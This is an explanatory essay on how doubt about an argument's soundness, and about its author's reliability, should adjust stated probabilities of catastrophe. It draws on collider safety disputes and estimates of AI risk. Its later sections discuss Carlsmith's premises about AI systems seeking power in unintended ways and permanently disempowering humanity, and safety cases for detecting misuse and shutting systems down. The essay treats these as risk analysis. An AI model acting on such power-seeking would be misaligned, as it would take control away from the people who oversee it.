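# How an Author's Reliability Bears on the Chance That an Unchecked Argument Is Flawed

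## Why a stated probability is not yet the one to believe

The flaw probability of an argument is the chance that it contains an error serious enough to undo its support for its conclusion. Anyone who relies on an argument without checking it needs an estimate of this chance. The estimate matters most when the conclusion is extreme, such as that a catastrophe is almost impossible or almost certain. Physicists and philosophers worked out much of the basic reasoning in disputes about the safety of particle colliders. The same reasoning applies to arguments that artificial intelligence will or will not cause a catastrophe, which often have many steps that few readers can check.

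A report on a possible catastrophe might, after many pages of physics, put the chance at one in a billion. A reader who cannot follow the physics still has to decide what probability to believe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argued in *Probing the Improbable* that using the report's figure directly would be naive. The report's authors are fallible, and among a billion arguments that look watertight, many will have hidden flaws.

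### From one in a billion to one in a million

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument is sound. The report's authors have calculated P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument holds. This is the stated probability. The reader wants P(X), which allows for the possibility of error, and an identity of probability theory connects the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

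The symbol ¬A means that the argument has a flaw, which is an error in its theory, model or calculation serious enough that the argument no longer supports its stated result. P(¬A) is the flaw probability. P(X|¬A) is the fallback probability, the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. An argument can allow for mistakes in some of its parts, but as Ord and colleagues point out, it cannot fully allow for its own failure without a further argument from outside.

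They filled in the formula with guesses. Suppose the argument looks very solid, and the reader gives it one chance in a thousand of a flaw. Suppose she also thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely even if the argument fails, and puts that at one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their work and brought the stated probability down to one in a trillion, the reader's answer would fall by about a tenth of one per cent. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible, which makes P(X|A) zero, would leave her at one in a million.

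The thousandfold jump depends heavily on the fallback probability, though, and nobody has a good way to estimate that number, as Ord and colleagues concede. A reader who put it at one in a million would arrive at about two in a billion, close to the report's own figure. Whatever the numbers, the formula implies that P(X) can never be lower than the flaw probability multiplied by the fallback probability. Anyone who believes a figure as low as one in a billion therefore has to defend a product that low, and the report does not provide that defense.

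### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts commonly distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about the values of its parameters. Ord and colleagues found this division too coarse because it leaves out arithmetic errors and failures of the background theory. They looked for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculations.

The theory is the general knowledge behind an argument, such as the laws of gravity or the accepted practice of a field. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. The true figure is more than a hundred times larger. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the inside of the Earth, so Kelvin could have checked every line and found nothing wrong.

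Experts who know a theory well can still leave something out of the model that applies it to a particular case. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers were leading specialists in a hard science and knew how high the stakes were. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

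The last place an argument can go wrong is in the calculation. The physics and the model of the Mars Climate Orbiter's path were fine, but NASA lost the spacecraft in 1999 because software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used Imperial units while NASA's own software used metric ones.

With T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the chance that the whole argument is sound becomes

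P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A theory can be adequate without being true. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, though it is useless for the orbitals of an electron. The formula assumes that a calculation is as likely to be right under a bad theory as under a good one, which seems fair. If each of the three factors is 99%, the argument has about a 97% chance of being sound. Ord and colleagues admit that the boundary between theory and model is less firm than the notation suggests. For example, a geologist who ignored radioactivity today would be making a modelling error, whereas Kelvin's omission of it was a failure of theory.

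### The strangelet argument

The dispute over collider safety provides a real argument to examine. In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei head-on. According to Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law article on the collider disputes, the worry began when a reader of *Scientific American* wrote in to ask about black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make one, but added that it might produce strangelets.

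A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks alongside the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Most theorists expect strangelets, if they exist, to be positively charged and harmless. A stable one with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the planet.

Two groups of physicists examined the danger. Brookhaven's director appointed a committee of four, Wilczek among them, which produced Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and colleagues (1999), *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a separate paper: Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*

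The usual reassurance in such cases is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar and colleagues saw a possible flaw in this argument. A cosmic ray that hits a nucleus at rest throws the debris forward at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up before it came to rest. At RHIC, where two beams of equal energy collide, a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

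They turned instead to the rare occasions when two cosmic rays of similar energy meet head-on in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would be slow enough to come to rest in the gas between the stars. They would end up inside new stars and convert them to strange matter, releasing energy much as a supernova does. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were raising that number by half. This limits the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet to less than 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the yearly risk comes out below 2 × 10⁻⁹, or two in a billion.

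Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. If each carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an error in the model or the calculation, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that Dar and colleagues had calculated. The comparison needs some care, because an error in the argument is not a catastrophe. For the error term to stay below two in a billion, the fallback probability would have to be under about one in 1.5 million. The count also treats every slip as fatal, whereas Dar and colleagues had picked pessimistic values along the way, so that a modest mistake could leave their conclusion standing. Even so, a single step with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a serious error would swamp the stated figure unless the fallback probability were itself tiny.

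Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, had seen the problem earlier. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he wrote that even a one-in-a-million probability of error is "far from negligible" for anyone trying to exclude a global catastrophe. He then found that both groups had misdescribed their own results (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003).

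Dar and colleagues had concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. They got this figure by taking the reciprocal of the bound on the yearly risk, which was two in a billion. But running a risk of that size every year for 500 million years gives a high probability of destroying the Earth. Over the ten years that Brookhaven planned, the bound allowed a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is an expected 120 deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

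The Brookhaven committee made a worse mistake. The first version of its report described a bound of roughly one in 10,000 on the destruction of the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that the committee was reassured by a calculation that assumes a catastrophe at RHIC is nearly certain. On that assumption, cosmic rays would have made some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if the chance of catastrophe at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be just one, and the Moon would have survived with probability e⁻¹, about 37%. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

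After Kent's criticisms, the committee withdrew its reassurances about the bounds and relied on theoretical arguments, which it considered sufficient on their own. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation based on the revised report, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old one. Ord and colleagues mention the matter in a footnote and allow that the mistakes may have been typesetting errors, a more charitable account than Kent's. Kent also made a mistake in his own paper, which he corrected in 2015. He had doubled one of the committee's figures when copying it, but this made no material difference to his argument.

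In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a different gap in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* The Earth's long survival does not by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival may be. To fill this gap, they argued that if such catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed much earlier than ours, so the Earth's late formation limits the rate to about one per billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven committee's estimate that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, and got a yearly accelerator risk below 10⁻¹².

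Ord and colleagues present this as a demonstrated flaw in a pivotal safety argument, one that the experts had missed for five years. It probably damages the strangelet case less than they imply. Dar and colleagues had relied on supernova rates in galaxies, and Tegmark and Bostrom themselves note that other planets and old stars supply evidence largely free of the bias. Vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state, is the scenario that such evidence can't test. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could observe it elsewhere and survive.

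The repair is also in dispute. Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that it contains a fundamental error. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date gives no information about the rate. The inference would work only if the same catastrophes could also stop planets from forming, which Kent thought implausible for most of the mechanisms in question, including strangelets. He added that the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten on the committee's most cautious assumptions. Ord and colleagues quote the 10⁻¹² without mentioning this objection, though they warn that the repair could be flawed. If Kent is right, the episode supports their general point more strongly than their account suggests.

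### Stacking arguments against black holes

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, revived the black hole question. By then the official reasons for confidence had changed more than once, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017). In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, an effect that no experiment had confirmed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it.

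The next attempt, Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), gave a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. First, several different physical theories imply that the black holes would decay rapidly, so they should vanish even if one theory is wrong. Second, if they were stable, cosmic rays would produce them too, and those with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or another body. The LHC could be uniquely dangerous only if stable black holes also shed their charge quickly, and the physics that would let them do this would very likely make them decay as well. If that reasoning also fails, either a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or it would grow so fast that black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars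 that astronomers can see.

Each layer addresses some of the possibilities that the previous one leaves open, and Ord and colleagues present the paper as a model of this approach. They also reply that separate arguments reduce the chance of error when others complain that the situation is hopeless because some chance of a flaw always remains. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

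That result depends heavily on the arguments being independent. In the RHIC debate, Kent had warned that theoretical arguments and astronomical bounds share assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could invalidate both. If several arguments rest on one premise that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being false, the chance that all of them are flawed is at least one in ten thousand, however many there are.

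CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group drew on the layered case in its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) and concluded that black holes "present no conceivable danger". Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to claim a figure that low without a substantive argument for it, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

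### Two objections

Doubt about an argument would seem to cut both ways: if the calculation is wrong, the true risk could be lower than the stated one as easily as higher. Ord and colleagues accept this for arguments in general but not for those that state a very low probability. A rearrangement of their formula shows why:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Doubt about an argument moves the estimate from the stated probability towards the fallback probability. If the stated probability is one in a billion, practically any fallback probability is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. For an argument that a catastrophe is nearly certain, doubt lowers it. However, "practically any" is a judgement about the fallback probability and does not follow from the formula.

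The other objection is that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove beyond all possible error that this will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism links the pencil to such a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two expected losses cancel. A collider is different because critics could name a mechanism, however speculative.

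Defenders of the LHC sometimes blurred this difference. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability of the machine making dragons that might eat us up, since quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance of almost anything. Johnson calls this a straw man, with some justification, because no critic had argued from that general possibility. But the pencil reply leaves much of the difficulty unresolved, because someone still has to decide which mechanisms are plausible, and the two sides often disagree about that.

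Ord and colleagues also applied the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and readers should take reports at face value. The reader from the opening example would then take a weighted average of the two answers, 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, and get about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Who is arguing

The formula needs a flaw probability, and Ord and colleagues took theirs from general error rates, such as retractions of scientific papers and dosing mistakes in hospitals. Such a rate is a base rate, the share of flawed arguments in a group of comparable ones, so it gives every author in the group the same number. They offer no way to adjust that number for the source, meaning the particular person or organisation that makes the argument. They set deliberate fraud aside in a footnote and discuss bias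 in two short passages. In one, they warn that people who want a certain answer while they build a model tend to reach it, whether they are advocates hoping for safety or protesters hoping to find danger. In the other, they recommend that a "red" team of devil's advocates attack the work of a "blue" team of assessors.

In the collider disputes, much could be known about the sources. Johnson reports that all five members of the LHC Safety Assessment Group came from CERN's own theory division. Mangano was one of them, and his co-author, Giddings, had been approved for a future visiting position at CERN. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, told a magazine that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". CERN's chief science officer, Jos Engelen, said that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than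 very small. Johnson's earlier article quotes the physicist Francesco Calogero, who found the RHIC reports "biased towards allaying fears".

These people had an incentive, since they stood to lose money, standing or something else if the public came to believe the opposite conclusion. It is harder to say how much that should count. Ellis explained his remark by saying that every new speculation runs into the same cosmic-ray argument, and a person who is right about that would also regard the outcome as foregone. Johnson thinks the changing rationales could be a sign of research that started from its conclusion, but honest assessors would also replace a weak rationale when they found a stronger one. CERN also could not easily have found outsiders, since by its own account half the world's particle physicists come there for their research.

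A source's reliability consists of competence and honesty. Competence is the ability to avoid and find flaws, and the best evidence of it is how well the source's earlier arguments held up once people could check them. The 1999 assurance that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, for example, held up for two years. Honesty is the willingness to report one's findings, including doubts. Engelen's instruction bears on honesty because it concerns what officials would tell the public, regardless of what they privately believed.

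It is not always easy for an outsider to tell incompetence from bias. Kent attributed the Brookhaven committee's "comfortable margin" to confusion, which is a failure of competence. But both RHIC groups erred on the side of reassurance, and confusion alone should sometimes lead people to overstate a risk. Two cases are too few to settle the question. A reader who wants to know how such a pattern should change her estimate needs a model of how a source's record and motives bear on it.

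There is a respectable case for ignoring the source and looking only at the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI, gave a precise version in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener rightly believes the geologist. If both then present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has at most a slight advantage.

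Yudkowsky explains this with a causal chain. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments produce belief among experts. Expert belief is therefore evidence of truth, but only by way of the arguments. Someone who already knows how good the arguments are learns nothing more from the experts:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Statisticians call this screening off. His example is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and leaves the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise that to 90%, and whether it is night no longer affects the estimate.

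Yudkowsky requires that the listener know enough to follow the technical case, which is otherwise just impressive noise. Even then, he still relies somewhat on authority, because an expert is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument omits, and because judging a step can take intuitions that come only with decades of practice. Facts about the speaker thus matter less the more fully the listener knows the argument, but they never quite stop mattering.

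The reader with the one-in-a-billion report is near the other end of that scale. She cannot tell whether the seventeenth of thirty steps holds. The report looks like a good argument, but a capable author could make a bad argument look the same. Since she cannot verify the argument herself, what she knows of the authors' competence and honesty is still evidence about how likely it is to be flawed.

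## What a possible flaw does to low, middling and near-certain estimates of AI risk

How much the authors' reliability matters depends on what they claim. Suppose a reader has three reports on AI and cannot check any of them. One puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, another at 10% and the third at 99%. These figures are made up, as are the flaw and fallback probabilities below, but the arithmetic works the same way for real ones.

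For the reassuring report, the reader allows a 5% chance of a flaw and thinks that a catastrophe would have a 2% chance if the report is flawed. The formula for combining the two cases gives

P(X) = (0.00001 × 0.95) + (0.02 × 0.05) ≈ 0.00101

or about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the stated figure. For the 10% report she allows a 30% chance of a flaw and a fallback probability of 5%, and arrives at 8.5%. For the 99% report she again allows a 30% chance of a flaw, with a fallback of 10%, and arrives at about 72%. The table repeats the exercise for sources that she trusts more.

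| Stated probability | Fallback probability | Flaw probability, less trusted source | Reader's estimate | Flaw probability, more trusted source | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 5% | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 30% | 8.5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 10% | 30% | about 72% | 10% | about 90% |

Greater trust in the source barely moves the estimate for the 10% report. The reader's estimate would be 10% if the source never erred and 5% if it always did. Reliability matters in proportion to the gap between the stated probability and the fallback, which is usually widest for extreme claims. Ord and colleagues give the example of an error term of 0.001 percentage points, which doubles an estimate of 0.001% but raises an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

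At the low end, the risk can rise a hundredfold and still change little in absolute terms. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. That would hardly matter for a house fire, but for a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, it raises the expected deaths from 80,000 to about eight million. At the high end, the absolute change is large. Humanity's chance of escape is 1% according to the 99% report, but 28% for the reader who doubts it.

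### What is left when an argument fails

Under the formula, finding a flaw in an argument for catastrophe doesn't justify an end to worry. If the 99% report turns out to be flawed, the reader goes back to her fallback probability of 10%. A flaw in the reassuring report leaves her at 2%, which is far from showing that a catastrophe is coming.

The fallback probability should reflect everything else the reader knows, including other arguments on the subject and the fact that this one failed. If a capable team tried hard to show that a system was safe and could not produce a sound argument, that is some evidence that the system is hard to make safe. A flawed argument may still support a weaker version of its conclusion, so the fallback can be quite close to the stated probability.

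The fallback is therefore as hard to estimate here as in the collider case, so two people can agree on a source's reliability and still draw very different conclusions from its report.

### Thirty steps

The strangelet argument had about 30 steps. If each step of an argument that long has a 1% chance of a fatal error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one fatal error is about 26%, even if a reader would trust any single step.

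Errors often share a cause. Suppose that one team in ten works carelessly and has a 10% chance of a fatal error at each step, while the other nine make no errors. The average step fails 1% of the time, but all the failures are in the careless team's work. The chance that a 30-step argument from a randomly chosen team has a flaw is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9³⁰), or a little under 10%. If a single cause made the steps either all fail or all succeed, the chance would be 1%.

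Clustering also makes it much more useful to know who wrote the argument. A reader should put the flaw probability at about 96% if the argument came from the careless team, and at zero if it came from any other team. If errors were independent and equally likely for every team, she would put it at 26% whichever team wrote the argument.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to quantify a many-step argument about AI catastrophe is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

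In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their median answers with Carlsmith's own.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
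| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
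| Product of the six | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith treated his 5% as a rough estimate. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever considerations were on his mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. That revision is well within his earlier range of 1% to 40%, so it shows that his estimate was unstable, but not that the argument had a flaw.

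Open Philanthropy also collected estimates from other reviewers. David Thorstad, a philosopher, arrived at 0.00002%, largely because he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, put the total at 0.4%, and Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, put it at 9%. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said 65%, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, said more than 77%.

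These people had all read the same report, and their answers differ by a factor of several million. Allowing for a possible flaw brings the highest and lowest estimates closer together. Suppose Thorstad's reasoning has a 5% chance of a flaw, with a fallback of 1%. The possible flaw alone then contributes 0.05%, about 2,500 times his figure. If Soares's reasoning has a 30% chance of a flaw and the fallback is 10%, his estimate falls from 77% to about 57%. Nanda's 9% would hardly change under either set of assumptions.

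A flaw in Carlsmith's argument would be something that distorts the estimate itself, such as a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or a failure to raise the later probabilities enough on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The possibility that a premise is false does not count, because his probabilities already allow for it. Correcting a flaw could raise or lower the estimate. With a 30% chance of a flaw, a fallback estimate of 2% would lower his 5% to about 4%, and a fallback estimate of 15% would raise it to 8%.

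### Does multiplying stages understate the risk?

Yudkowsky thinks that flaws in this kind of argument tend to lower the resulting probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* defines the fallacy as listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a small number, a method that can make almost anything look unlikely.

The standard example is from the 2016 Republican primaries. Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 1.6% overall. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The multiple stage fallacy* that by the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. According to Arbital, a low estimate may still have been reasonable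 at the start, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have a 50% chance at each of the last two.

Yudkowsky attributes the fallacy to three errors. The most important is a failure to update. Each stage's probability must be estimated as if all the earlier stages had happened, and people find it hard to imagine how different the world would then look. For example, if a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the chance of ten heads in a row is a half, because the first toss determines the rest. Multiplying ten halves would give about 1 in 1,000. The second error is forgetting that an outcome may have other routes that skip some of the stages. The third is avoiding extreme probabilities, so that every added stage lowers the product. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated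 sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

One case he called egregious was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) accepted that people can misuse the method.

Soares applied the criticism to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number much too low. He expected civilisation to respond incompetently, and he thought it more natural to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the people who might have stopped them have failed several times. He thought this should make the next failure considerably more likely than 40%.

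Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He warns that readers may treat the premises as less connected than they are, that the answer may depend on the number of premises, and that catastrophe could come without all six being true. For this last reason he would have added a percentage point or two to his 5%. He also recast the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he had adjusted the numbers to agree with one another. He defends the general approach by noting that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes really do require many.

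The superforecasters' answers allow a rough test. Their overall probability for the catastrophe was 1%, five times the product of their median answers to the six premises. Kokotajlo's overall probability was 65%, also well above the product of his six answers, which is about 44%. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict both results. However, the superforecasters' gap may be partly an artefact, since the median for each premise can come from a different person and the product of medians need not match anyone's view. Most of the other reviewers gave totals that agree with their products, but they may have calculated those totals by multiplying their answers, so their figures are weak evidence.

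An estimate can just as easily come out too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that listing many separate routes to an outcome and adding up slightly inflated probabilities will make it look very likely. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, though if they are independent the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. Soares's preferred framing has a similar weakness. If survival requires ten things to go right, and a cautious forecaster won't go above 80% for any of them, the chance of survival comes out at 11%. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities would lower the estimate of catastrophe in Carlsmith's framing but raises it in Soares's. A reader who suspects this bias has to check which outcome the author broke into stages before deciding whether to raise or lower the estimate.

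### Confidence inside and outside an argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) called these two kinds of probability the confidence inside an argument and the confidence outside it. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent better than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. That stated probability is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it also allows for a flaw in the model. If a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, and would call the race even without it, the challenger's chance is about 1 in 200.

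It is often unclear whether a published estimate of AI risk gives inside or outside confidence. Carlsmith suspected that detailed pictures of the future tend to be wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both when he chose his numbers, though only "hazily". His 5% is already partly an outside figure, so a reader who lowers it for the same reasons counts those doubts twice.

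*In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on how far to defer to other people, recommends keeping the credence someone reaches by their own lights separate from the one they hold after taking account of what their peers think. For example, the first might be 0.8 and the second 0.6. The essay argues that the 0.8 is usually the more useful number to publish, because other people can then combine it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice. Carlsmith's practice makes it harder to combine estimates this way.

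Some extreme probabilities are justified, but Alexander's distinction can also tempt people to object to any probability simply because it is extreme. A careful person with a calculator could probably sort the first thousand odd numbers into primes and non-primes with at most one mistake. They would have good grounds for very high confidence in each answer, since the method is simple and anyone can check it. The probability that an argument is flawed should likewise come from evidence about the argument and its source, not from a general feeling that nobody can be so sure.

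### Whether such numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Their objection is strong. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory. Nobody has a count of past AI catastrophes or a tested theory of how advanced AI systems will behave, so the estimates in Carlsmith's table rest on judgement. The flaw calculation adds two more judgements, the flaw probability and the fallback.

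Carlsmith accepts that his numbers are subjective and that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. He gives them anyway because he thinks a phrase like "significant risk" communicates even less and makes disagreements harder to locate. He also points out that people who try to influence the future are betting on it whether or not they write down a forecast. A government that ignores AI risk acts as if the probability were low, a judgement no better founded than his.

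In the study behind *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, numbers helped to locate a disagreement precisely but did little to reduce it. People who were worried about AI worked with sceptics to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would do most to change their minds. They found such questions, but the two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one point.

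A reader who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts can still use the formula to test whether a claim's precision is justified. If the reassuring report has a 5% chance of a flaw and the fallback is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, her estimate ranges from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 200. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but all of it is well above the report's figure of 1 in 100,000. She can therefore reject that figure without having a better one, provided she has grounds for thinking the fallback is at least 0.1%.

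### How sure a safety case can be

AI developers face this problem when they argue that a new system is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, for a claim about a system's safety. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how much confidence such an argument can justify in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They worked with a template for showing that an AI system could not give serious help to cyberattackers. The template's main claim, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", contains no number.

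They compare the problem to judging a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If 19 out of 20 such forecasts have come true, a listener can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% comes from the forecaster's record, not the forecast itself. A safety case for a new kind of AI system has no comparable record, so its readers have to build their confidence from the parts of the argument.

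Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small fragment of the template. The fragment claims that if attackers find a new way to use the system, the developer will take it offline within seven days. This requires the developer to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five and shut the system down within one more. Each of these claims needs evidence, together with a supporting claim that the evidence is relevant, and a further claim has to tie the three together. That makes seven components. If all of them must hold, and they are independent, then 95% confidence in the whole requires a confidence p in each such that

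p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of the seven, and the full safety case is much larger than this fragment. When they tried more modest values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three main claims, confidence in the whole fell to about 20%.

They also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about the components and subtracts the total from one. The total is exact only if no two components can be wrong at once, although they state that it is exact when the doubts are independent. Independent doubts make it slightly too high, by about a tenth of a percentage point for seven doubts of 0.7% each. This is an error but not a flaw, because their conclusion still holds.

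The assumption of independence matters more. Barrett and colleagues note that detection, revision and shutdown may depend on the same people and budget. An overstretched team could then fail at all three together, which makes the chance that everything works higher than the product suggests, but also means that one weakness can disable several protections at once. Multiplication also puts thorough developers at a disadvantage, much as it does in the multiple-stage dispute, because a developer who spells out one more assumption gets a lower calculated confidence than one who leaves it unstated. The method's inventors suggest raising the figure by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make safety cases hard to compare.

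With a fallback of 2%, a 5% doubt about a safety case adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. To claim a risk of no more than 1 in 100,000 with the same fallback, a developer would need the chance of a flaw to be below 0.05%, which would require about 99.993% confidence in each of the seven components. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might do better to make a weaker numerical claim, for instance that the chance of damage above a certain sum is no more than some percentage. Such a claim would be easier to defend and would give readers a probability to work with.

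They asked language models to play a panel of experts and put figures on specific doubts. The models gave a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure would bias their tests, and a 67% chance that developers would have an incentive not to shut a system down. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, which shows that the procedure is consistent, but the estimates could still be wrong. They also describe a template whose weaknesses nobody had yet tried to fix.

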